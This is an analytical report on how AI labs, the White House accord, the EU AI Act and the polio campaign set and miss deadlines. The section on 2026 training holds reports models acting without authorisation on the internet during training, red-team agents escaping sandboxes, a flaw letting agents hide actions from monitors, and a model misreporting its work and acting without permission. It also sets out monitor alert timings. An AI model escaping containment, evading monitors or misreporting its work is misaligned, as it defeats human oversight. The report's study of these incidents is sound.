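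Anthropic removed the red-teaming goal from the roadmap without setting a harder one. It had promised to set new goals whenever it achieved old ones, and it added several in other areas on the same day. Whether those additions fulfill the promise depends on how closely a new goal must match the subject of the old one.

#### Goals that ended on time, or nearly

Some customers have a "zero data retention" arrangement, under which Anthropic does not keep their data. This protects sensitive information but makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic promised to finish an internal report on its retention policies by 1 April. It also promised that, within six weeks of finishing, it would either publish a new goal or announce that it would not. It completed the report on 29 March and announced on 5 May that there would be no new goal.

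Both steps were on time, and nothing suggests a failure to execute. But the follow-up was hard to fail, since announcing that there would be no goal counted as success. Anthropic explained that it had started a major project on data retention for certain future models and that its internal processes would move the project along well enough without a public date. That may be true, but it is an odd explanation to find on this page, because one of Anthropic's two stated reasons for having a roadmap is that public goals help move work along. Without a public date, outsiders can't tell whether the new project is late.

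Anthropic's policy proposals for governments were due on 1 July. On 8 July the company logged that its Advanced AI Framework met this goal, but it did not give the framework's publication date, so the entry alone does not show whether the proposals were a week late or only the logging was. The company did not change the goal before declaring it met. On 29 July Anthropic also corrected a typing error that had given the security study's deadline as 15 September instead of 30 September. Without the log, someone comparing two copies of the page would have seen an unexplained two-week extension.

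#### The alignment goal

Claude's Constitution is a public document that describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have. In February, the company set a goal, due on 1 October, of checking more systematically that its training and models matched the document. Part of the goal was to update the public text within 90 days of a relevant internal update. In July, Anthropic changed this so that the 90 days start when it deploys a model trained on the updated text.

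Anthropic called this a clarification, but it can delay publication. Suppose the company revises the Constitution on 1 January and first deploys a model trained on the revision on 1 May. The public would have the new text by 1 April under the old wording, but might wait until 30 July under the new one. A decent argument for the change is that a text no deployed model has been trained on could mislead readers, but Anthropic did not make that argument in the log. In this report's terms, the change was a small extension.

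Anthropic retired the goal on 19 October, eighteen days after the whole goal was due. The company had done much of the work. The Constitution was public and up to date, and every alignment assessment measured the model against it. Interpretability, meaning methods for examining a model's internal workings, had become an important part of those assessments, although Anthropic had initially been less confident about that part of the goal.

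Anthropic had cut back on two other parts. One was a check on a representative sample of training data for conflicts with the Constitution. The company stopped running it routinely after it found nothing that existing reviews had missed, and a recent re-run again found nothing. This change of plan was based on evidence, and it passes the company's test. But the check was designed to look for glaring conflicts that Claude itself could detect, so a clean result is weak evidence about problems that Claude would miss.

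The shortfall in testing its own alignment arguments is harder to excuse. Anthropic wanted to find out whether its assessments would catch a misaligned model. One way to test this is to deliberately train a model to misbehave and see whether the assessment detects the misbehavior. Anthropic did some of this and published the findings, but "not as extensively as we had intended". In February it had written that it had done several limited exercises and would need more before it could call the testing thorough. It therefore knew about the gap, gave itself until October to close it, and did not fully do so. Under its own standard, this entry most needed an explanation, but Anthropic gave none, so readers cannot tell whether it chose to do something more valuable or was unable to do the work.

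Anthropic removed the goal while it considers which alignment goals are most effective. It could have set a new date for the missing tests, which would have been an ordinary extension, or logged the goal as partly met, which would have left a visible miss. Alignment is now the only one of the roadmap's four areas with no dated goal of its own, apart from the 90-day rule. Yet Anthropic still expects to have consistent alignment audits in place by the time its systems can automate the work of top research teams, which it considers plausible as soon as early 2027. This comes closer to moving the goalposts than anything else in the log. However, the public knows about the shortfall only because Anthropic wrote it down, and a company that wanted to hide it could have just marked the goal "completed".

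#### What is still due

Four of Anthropic's goals fall due between mid-December 2026 and mid-January 2027. The first, due on 15 December, is a policy proposal on how governments can support evaluators who work inside AI companies. The roadmap still listed it as outstanding on 24 November. Two more are due on 1 January. One is a system that investigates misuse of Anthropic's models with little or no human help, starting with cyber attacks. The other is central records of the company's critical development work for AI to check. Anthropic will meet the last goal if, by 15 January, it either publishes proposals on managing the pace of AI development or explains why it decided not to.

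Anthropic alone decides whether it has met these goals, and missing one does not delay any model. The roadmap is still a much better record than the one the Seoul signatories left, because it preserves the original goals and dates.

### The White House accord

President Trump and six technology companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Later reports refer to xAI as SpaceX. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

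The text, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length, describes four layers of oversight. Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially around cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team will check that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor or evaluator will check it independently. A committee of independent directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

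According to The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026), the original accord the companies signed had no firm deadlines and left it unclear what would happen if a company did not comply. Until December, then, no company could be late, though one that still had no auditor after a year would have looked bad.

That changed on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead the task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The White House posted a statement on X after the meeting. The table combines the passages the broadcaster CNA quoted from the statement with the fuller summary in Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA*.

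| Due date | What each company is to do | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | Agreed |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process and timeline for internal technical controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security | Agreed |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place | Committed |
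| 31 January 2027 | Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "Will aim to" |

By the end of December a company must have a team, a contract with an auditor and a plan for controls, and by the end of January, standards for those controls. None of these is a working safeguard, and the reported terms set no date by which the controls must work or the auditor must finish an audit. A company could hire its auditor on 31 December, receive the first findings a year later and still have met every date in the table.

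The companies also have a good deal of say over what counts, because the January standards are internal. The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. They stressed the need to develop standards for auditing such controls, which suggests that the auditing standards are not ready. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. Two companies could therefore both report on 31 January that they have minimum standards and mean quite different things.

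The board committees' meeting is only an aim, so The News International went too far in calling the new dates firm deadlines. The meeting is also the only item in the table under which anyone has to judge whether a company is keeping the accord, and a committee of the company's own board does the judging. Of the other items, the statement calls for an announcement only about the process for controls. Unless the companies choose to name their auditors, the public may not find out on New Year's Day whether all six have one.

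The published terms attach no penalty to a missed date and do not require a company to hold back a model until it catches up. Trump called the accord morally binding, but his description gives nobody a way to enforce it. In October the task force warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported this as part of a message telling the companies to report incidents. The warning was probably not about missed dates, since the dates did not yet exist.

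Missing a date could still have consequences in two ways. The signatories accepted in the accord that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and a company that ignored its own dates would strengthen the case for doing so. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against businesses that deceive consumers, and its chairman helps to lead the task force. He might look into a company that announced it had an auditor when it had none, but probably not one that admitted it was late.

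## Training and releases held back in 2026

A company that misses a date in the White House accord can keep training and releasing models. But between July and November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most capable models because they judged their own safeguards inadequate. The training pauses that summer and in September came after models had acted without authorisation on the internet or in other organisations' computers during tests or training.

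Most of these holds applied to reinforcement learning (RL), the later stage of training, in which a model practises tasks and earns a reward for doing them well. The model often runs code and uses tools as it practises, so a badly isolated run can do harm outside the company even before release. Anthropic's last hold applied to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, which gives a model its basic abilities.

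| Company | Work held back | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, after the July incident | 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August | 18 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Several weeks, mostly over by 31 August | 31 August |
| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of frontier models | About 20 September to 1 October | Late September |
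| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Scrapped | Late September |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November to January at the earliest | 30 November, and probably 26 October |

### OpenAI's holds in August

After the July incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet through tools. It soon provided a more restricted way to run code, then decided which workloads could safely resume, one at a time. OpenAI described these steps on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it also disclosed the two-week pause in reinforcement learning and said its largest planned run was still on hold.

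On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of cyber ability in Astra, its next flagship model. Its framework calls for a halt to development at that level, but OpenAI let some Astra work continue because it already met the new security requirements. A significant number of other workloads were still on hold on 18 August.

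That is a reasonable way to run a hold, since the danger comes from badly protected work. But during those weeks OpenAI was judging its own work against requirements it was still writing. A White House official told Axios that the company had voluntarily informed the administration of its plans to delay the release (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). That notice did not give the government a say in the decision.

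Before starting the largest run, OpenAI wanted more evidence of alignment, which it hoped to get from smaller training runs and evaluations. It did not publish a threshold for sufficient evidence. On 1 September it reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had restarted the run on 28 August, once the new safety and security requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold.

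OpenAI published some test results. In a simulated cyber test that gave models a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead of doing the task, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. Astra also refused 91.5 percent of requests designed to get past its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 percent for Sol. These are large improvements, but they describe the version of Astra that OpenAI was about to release, while the training run it held back was for later versions. The results also come from the company's own tests, which the model may have recognised as tests.

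OpenAI tightened its safeguards with the restart and now requires its new monitoring for all RL training and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol. It estimated that the monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing used to run the monitored models.

### Anthropic's pause in August

Anthropic disclosed its own pause on 31 August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), when most of it was over. The company had closed its higher-risk RL environments, the simulated settings where its unreleased models practise, for several weeks. According to OODA Loop, most RL had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still closed pending a manual review or better monitoring tools. This condition is more specific than OpenAI's because it ties the reopening of each environment to a particular step, although Anthropic still decided whether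 a review was good enough.

The company also stopped outside cyber tests of its unreleased models for several weeks and its in-house tests for a shorter time. It resumed the outside tests after deploying new safeguards, Reuters reported. Stopping tests that had gone wrong was sensible, but developers also use those tests to learn what a new model can do. If training continues during a pause in testing, the developer knows less about the model it is building.

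ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* noted that Anthropic was only "planning" an independent review of its incidents with METR, so the company had restarted most of its training before the review took place. OpenAI had already published METR's review of the July incident, but it did not list outside approval among its conditions for restarting.

### OpenAI's second pause and the scrapped release

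OpenAI paused training again on about 20 September, a little over three weeks after restarting its largest run. The new incident involved unauthorised internet access, which the August controls were meant to prevent. OpenAI had said in August that it was designing those controls so that no single compromise would let a model escape. It was still moving work over to them at the time, so the run may not have had their full protection. Either way, the incident counts against the company's judgment in August that its frontier training was safe enough to resume.

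OpenAI ended the second pause on 1 October, when it resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models, but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For those three weeks, an outsider relying on the company's announcements would have thought the pause was still in force.

OpenAI based the restart on red-teaming. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments, and some reached the live internet. The company fixed the weaknesses they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as concluding that the tests had found no way onto the internet that was both trivial to use and invisible to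 its monitors.

The exercise was a real test, since the defences failed parts of it. However, the conclusion does not rule out an escape route that is hard to find, or an easy one that the monitors would notice. An easy route is acceptable only if someone can stop the model in time. Under the procedure OpenAI described in August, it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying activity. Staff then had another 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm before they were expected to stop the work. An hour is a long time for a fast agent with an internet connection, although the company may have shortened it since.

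Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had done a pilot review of some of OpenAI's internal systems. On 22 October they reported that they had found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reported that the two groups had not verified the fixes. Their review was also separate from the decision to restart, and the public has mainly OpenAI's own account of that decision.

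OpenAI also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, but said the model was not one of those whose training it had paused. The newsletter thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, who said the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

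OpenAI had a usable baseline in the earlier model and kept to that baseline. It dropped this version without setting a new release date, and hopes to train future models from the same base. But outsiders can't check its assessment of a model they have never used. Sam Altman, the chief executive, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. If so, OpenAI had both safety and commercial reasons to drop the model, and the case is weak evidence of what it would do with an unsafe model that customers wanted.

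Around the same time, OpenAI published guidelines for documenting the safety of a training run before it begins. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would approve runs. The guidelines also cover dissenting views, audits and the ability to pause or roll back a run. OpenAI treats a full "safety case", the structured argument about risk that aviation and nuclear power use, as a goal. thezvi thought the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out, but also wanted the board and technical staff to have a veto, which would still keep the decision inside the company.

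### Anthropic's delay of its next model

On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had raised the standards it requires before training a new generation of models, and wanted more time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay.

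Anthropic had already moved dozens of employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It had also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These are signs of real effort, but the number of fixes doesn't measure how many serious faults remain.

UA.News' *US company Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks* reported two smaller holds alongside the main one: Anthropic postponed the general release of some advanced models while it improved its tools for detecting misuse, and delayed the full internal deployment of another for more testing and monitoring. Smaller-scale research continued. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reported that Amodei acknowledged in the notes to his essay that this research would recover part of the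 lost time, but by no means all of it.

The plan has two good features. Anthropic did not wait for something to go wrong, unlike in the earlier training pauses. It also made ending the delay depend on progress, since Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. In both respects the plan resembles the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February, except that the company now chooses when to pause.

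The main weakness is that "satisfied" has no public definition. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sharply critical essay by a software developer, rightly points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day training starts, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is sufficient. Without the exact starting date, no one can measure how far the schedule moved, because the announced months fit any delay from six weeks (20 November to 1 January) to thirteen (1 November to 31 January).

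Anthropic's share prospectus, filed on 26 October, disclosed a recent decision to delay the pretraining of a new model "for more than a month" to better protect the weights from theft. Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) instead describes a pause of more than a month in training. The first reading seems more likely. Both accounts of the filing mention a decision to delay pretraining, which fits a postponed start, and the length and purpose roughly match.

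If it is the same delay, Anthropic put the decision on record in its prospectus before November began, so it cannot have invented the delay afterwards to explain a late start. The prospectus is better evidence than an essay by the chief executive because, as Tech Trenches concedes, a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The earlier record is also a reason not to treat the November announcement as a fresh sacrifice. The reported passage from the prospectus concerned theft, and the essay added alignment. Anthropic may have raised its standards in the five weeks between them, or the prospectus may have given only the reason most relevant to investors.

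An evaluator working inside the company could easily confirm the old and new dates and check whether the work in between had been done. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. But thezvi, reviewing Amodei's essay, found that the companies were giving less than that, partly to protect their intellectual property.

The remaining criticism is that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. These releases are consistent with the delay, because those models were already trained and the delay concerns a later one. But they mean that customers and investors had so far had to give up only the models whose general release was on hold. The share price rose 15.9 percent on the day the delay was announced, according to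 an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Some of that rise may have come from index funds, which had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding it to its global indexes.

### What the holds cost

Rivals kept releasing models. *Skynet With A Press Office* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google said the last ranked first on an index of coding agents. The source is partisan, so its count needs some caution. On the day Amodei's essay was published, OpenAI's leaders published a call for limits on superintelligence, without a timeline or numerical threshold.

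This supports one part of the case against slowing down alone, that competitors carry on. It is much weaker evidence of how much ground a developer loses by slowing down. By 18 November Anthropic was at most eighteen days behind its original schedule, so the delay can hardly have helped Google with models it had already built.

Amodei called six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only an eighth to a quarter of the lead over China. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about 27 percent in six weeks but only 8 percent in two, so OpenAI's pauses were comparatively small. Both companies probably lost less progress than these estimates because they kept some research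 going.

OpenAI's experience suggests that a developer can hold back a model briefly without losing much ground. It released Astra in September, weeks after its first pause, and the model impressed people so much that thezvi listed it in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* among the reasons Anthropic had struggled that summer. By late October, the same writer thought Opus 5.5 was clearly the best model available. Anthropic therefore began its delay with a lead, which was safer because OpenAI had scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra. How much ground a developer loses by holding back depends partly on whether a rival is doing the same.

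A longer hold may set a developer back more. In October Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June. He had an interest in stressing the loss, but the claim is plausible given that the hold lasted four months.

The November delay would reduce Anthropic's revenue only later, when its next model reaches customers after it otherwise would have. More than 80 percent of the company's revenue in its latest reported quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Safak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Anthropic also warned in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to less careful competitors. If the work isn't finished in January, Anthropic will have to weigh a longer delay against the lost revenue, now under scrutiny from public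 shareholders.

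## The EU AI Act: late standards and postponed duties

Changing a date in the European Union's AI Act takes a new law, whereas Anthropic's managers can move the start of a training run by themselves. The European Commission proposes the law, and the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, must both pass it. In 2026 they passed one that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the first of those duties were due to start. The dates for the duties on general-purpose models, which cover frontier AI, did not change.

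### Duties that needed standards

The Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. The original dates in the table come from Eurlexa's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). The new dates come from the amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

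| What starts | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on certain uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged, with two more bans from 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to fine developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

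Whether a system is high-risk under the Act depends on its use. One high-risk group is stand-alone systems, including those for employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review. The other is AI in products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Companies that develop either kind must meet requirements on data, documentation, human oversight and robustness.

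The Act states these requirements in general terms. For example, it requires an appropriate level of accuracy but doesn't give a number. A harmonised standard is a technical document that turns such a requirement into tests and procedures, and regulators presume that a company following it complies. Standards are voluntary, but a company without one must work out for itself how to meet the requirement and be ready to defend its answer.

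Some product laws let manufacturers check their own products if they follow harmonised standards. If a product contains high-risk AI, its manufacturer can do this only if standards, or substitutes called common specifications, also cover all the AI requirements. Otherwise, the manufacturer needs an outside assessor.

The Commission had asked the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by 30 April 2025, fifteen months before the first high-risk duties were due to apply. In March 2026, two parliamentary committees backed delaying those duties because key standards might not be ready by that August, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*. Member states were late in setting up national authorities and designating assessors, and the Commission was late with its guidance and common specifications.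 The companies that would have to comply had not missed a deadline, although many of the experts who write European standards work for companies.

### A condition or a fixed date

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), dated 19 November, tied the start of the duties to a Commission decision confirming that adequate support for compliance was available. Duties for stand-alone systems would begin six months after the decision, and duties for AI in products twelve months after it. If the decision came too late or never came, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Parliament and the Council dropped the condition and kept only these fixed dates.

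Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, a stand-alone high-risk system. The date of the Commission's decision would determine when the company's duties start, as follows.

| Commission confirms that support is ready | Start under the proposal | Start under the adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December 2026 (early) | 1 June 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
| 1 October 2027 (late) | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |
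| 1 March 2028 (very late) | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 |

If the standards are early, job applicants wait six months longer for protection under the adopted law than under the proposal. If the standards are late, both give the same result, and the company has two months to adapt instead of six. If they are very late, the company must comply without them for three months. The proposal would have made a difference only if the Commission had issued its decision before 2 June 2027, or before 2 August 2027 for AI in products.

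The adopted law therefore never protects people sooner than the proposal would have, and sometimes protects them later. Legislators accepted this in exchange for "predictability and legal certainty", the purpose of the fixed dates according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*, a repost of Parliament's press release. Under the proposal, as the law firm William Fry had explained in *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025), nobody knew when the standards would be in place or when the Commission would make its decision. A company might have had to plan for any start date within a period of more than a year, and then been given six months' notice of the actual date.

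Two other good arguments support fixed dates, though legislators do not seem to have relied on them. First, the condition gave the Commission a lot of discretion, because "adequate" support could include its own guidelines as well as standards, and the Commission had no deadline for deciding. It would have been judging whether work it was partly responsible for was finished. Second, the condition gave companies a reason to want the standards late, since early standards would have brought their duties forward. With a fixed date, early standards give companies more time to prepare.

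How much legislators gave up for certainty depends on how likely the standards were to be ready by mid-2027. Given the delays so far, that was probably not very likely, so they gave up fairly little.

The adopted law's main weakness is that it sets no date for the standards themselves. Only the preamble instructs the Commission to ensure that support is in place "in due time". Some supporting documents have deadlines, but the guidance on monitoring systems after sale is not due until 2 September 2027, three months before the stand-alone duties begin. If the standards are late again, companies will have to comply without them or legislators will have to postpone the duties again.

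EU lawmakers have shown that they can postpone deadlines quickly. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that they separated the AI amendments from a wider package and fast-tracked them to beat the August deadline, in a process that took just over eight months. William Fry had advised companies to keep preparing in case the law did not pass in time. Companies that followed this sensible advice spent money earlier than they needed to, and more of them may count on another extension next time.

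### Systems sold during the delay

The extension also lets more systems qualify for a permanent exemption. The high-risk duties do not apply to a system that was on the market before they began, unless its design later changes significantly. A company that has lawfully sold one unit by then can keep selling the same unchanged model without meeting the duties.

If the company in the example launches its hiring software in October 2027, it can keep selling that version for years without meeting the high-risk requirements. Under the original calendar, it would have had to comply from the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Companies update software often, so many products will probably lose the exemption fairly soon. But the rule gives a company a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid large changes, including some that would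 make the product safer.

The Commission said its proposal would not alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights because it did not change the scope or substance of the requirements. But the delay itself affects rights, because a person whom biased software rejects for a job in early 2027 loses a protection that the old calendar would have provided. The Commission also declined to carry out an impact assessment, saying there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared". It could have compared tying the start of the duties to a condition with setting a fixed date, and legislators later reversed its choice between the two.

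### What else the law changed

Legislators added two bans that were not in the proposal. From 2 December 2026, nobody may sell or use AI to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or to make child sexual abuse material. The ban on selling also covers systems built for other purposes if they can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards. Adding bans like these can delay a law. When Spain proposed a new prohibition during the negotiations, Belgium supported its aim but objected to letting it hold up the omnibus, according to comments circulated by the Council of the EU.

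Legislators were also stricter than the Commission on some smaller points. They gave generative AI systems already on the market four extra months to start marking their output as artificial, instead of the six the Commission had proposed. The Commission had also wanted to delete the duty to register systems that a company has judged exempt from the high-risk rules. Legislators kept it, although companies now have to submit less information.

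Other changes lowered the target. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. The law also narrows the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems in products count as high-risk. It moves machinery out of the Act's main high-risk rules and into the EU's machinery law, to which the Commission must add equivalent requirements by August 2028.

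Enforcement became more centralized. The AI Office, which is part of the Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, and for AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. It can inspect premises, impose fines and charge a company up to 5 percent of its average daily income or turnover for each day it fails to cooperate. This deals with one cause of the delay, since the AI Office does not have to wait for national governments to set up their authorities. But the Commission estimated that these tasks, as it had proposed them, would take 53 staff, of whom it could transfer only 15 from other work.

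None of this compensates the people who lose protection in the meantime. The new bans mostly protect other people from a different harm, and the AI Office would not normally supervise the hiring software if an independent company had built it on someone else's model.

ComplexDiscovery's *Parliament hits pause on high-risk AI rules and bans nudifier apps* reports that the Center for Democracy and Technology and other civil-society groups warned that the package weakens safeguards for fundamental rights, even with the ban on intimate images. The exemption for systems sold during the delay is probably the best evidence for their view. Europe's data protection authorities had also raised concerns in a January 2026 joint opinion, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard thought the Council's position reflected some of these concerns.

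Industry's most practical complaint was that companies could not tell what compliance required. In HackerNoon's *EU's AI Omnibus pivoting from regulation to active deployment*, Ashley Casovan of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, said clearer guidance could make compliance more cost-effective. Companies had also long complained that member states interpreted the rules differently, a problem that central enforcement may reduce. These are good reasons to want standards, but they do not show that every requirement had to wait for them, because a company can keep records and assign someone to oversee a system before it knows which accuracy test to run.

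Parliament approved the final law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). In March it had backed its negotiating position by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions. Support had weakened, though the totals do not show whether the delay or another part of the package was the reason. The Council approved the law on 29 June.

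### Why the general-purpose date held

The high-risk rules mostly do not govern frontier models. If a company builds hiring software on a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, that company has the main duties. The model's developer has to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. The developer's own duties come from the general-purpose part of the Act and include documenting the model and, for the most capable models, assessing and reducing severe risks.

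The code of practice for this part of the Act was also late. It gives developers one way to show that they comply, and it covers revisions to their safety frameworks. It was due on 2 May 2025 but appeared on 10 July, ten weeks late. The duties still began on 2 August, so developers had only 23 days with the final text before then. The Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later, and the omnibus did not postpone it. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

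Industry pressure does not explain well why only the high-risk duties were delayed. In early July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies asked for a two-year pause covering both parts of the Act. The Commission refused, but four months later it proposed delaying the high-risk part alone. The missing standards were therefore probably a real reason for the delay. However, the refusal came only a month before the general-purpose duties began. It was almost certainly too late to move that date by then, since even the fast-tracked omnibus took eight months.

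The code was also easier to finish. The AI Office organised the outside experts who drafted it and could press them to deliver, whereas the standards bodies are independent and work by consensus. Only a few companies develop general-purpose models, and the Commission alone supervises them. The high-risk rules apply to far more companies and needed working authorities across the EU.

Keeping the general-purpose date also carried little risk for developers, because they could not be fined during the first year. Legislators could have tried the same approach for stand-alone high-risk systems, starting the duties in August 2026 and the fines later. Most developers of these systems assess their own compliance, so the shortage of outside assessors would not have kept them off the market. This approach would also have kept the original cut-off for the exemption. AI in products such as medical devices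 is a harder case, because a manufacturer that needs an outside assessor cannot legally sell the product if it can't find one. The argument for postponement is therefore stronger for products, yet they got twelve extra months and stand-alone systems got sixteen. Stand-alone systems probably got longer because their duties were due a year earlier, when the standards were furthest from ready.

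## Missed public-health targets: polio eradication and HIV treatment

The EU has postponed its high-risk duties once, whereas the campaign to eradicate polio has missed its date for stopping the disease six times, and each time its leaders set another. The campaign began on 13 May 1988, when the World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of the World Health Organization's member states, adopted the resolution *Global eradication of poliomyelitis by the year 2000*. Polio paralysed about 350,000 children in 125 countries that year, according to NDTV's *Why People Still Get Polio In Some Countries And Not In Others*.

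The Assembly had some reason for optimism. More than half of infants in developing countries were getting their routine vaccines, and the Assembly expected that share to keep rising quickly. WHO's *Eradication of poliomyelitis* (1999) reported that by March 1999 routine services were delivering polio vaccine to 80 percent of the world's infants. But high average coverage was not enough, because the virus survives in the places where coverage is lowest.

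### Six missed dates

The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI) runs the campaign. Its partners are WHO, UNICEF, Rotary International, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the Gates Foundation and the vaccine fund Gavi. The table lists GPEI's target dates for stopping wild (naturally occurring) poliovirus. The case numbers are WHO's full-year counts of wild polio.

| Date promised | Wild cases that year | New date | Change of method |
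|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2000 | 719 | 2005 | More national vaccination days, with teams going house to house |
| End of 2005 | About 2,000 | 2012 | Oral vaccines aimed at one or two types of the virus instead of all three |
| End of 2012 | 223 | 2014 | Emergency status; plans to add an injected vaccine and withdraw the oral one in steps |
| End of 2014 | 359 | 2016 | Vaccination of travellers from affected countries; type 2 removed from the oral vaccine |
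| End of 2016 | 37 | 2023 | A more stable oral vaccine against type 2 outbreaks |
| End of 2023 | 12 | 2026 | Closer checks for missed children; more work in the areas at highest risk |

The table leaves out some intermediate plans, which had their own dates. It also makes progress look steadier than it was, because cases rose to 99 in 2024.

The latest extension is the best documented. In July 2024, GPEI's Polio Oversight Board moved the deadline for certifying the eradication of wild poliovirus from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027. It set the end of 2029 as the deadline for certifying the end of type 2 vaccine-derived outbreaks. GPEI's *Polio eradication strategy 2022-2026* (2024) attributes the delay to conflict, the pandemic's damage to routine vaccination, interrupted vaccine supplies and larger outbreaks than expected, and acknowledges that the quality of GPEI's own campaigns was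 inconsistent. GPEI kept the strategy and promised to carry it out better.

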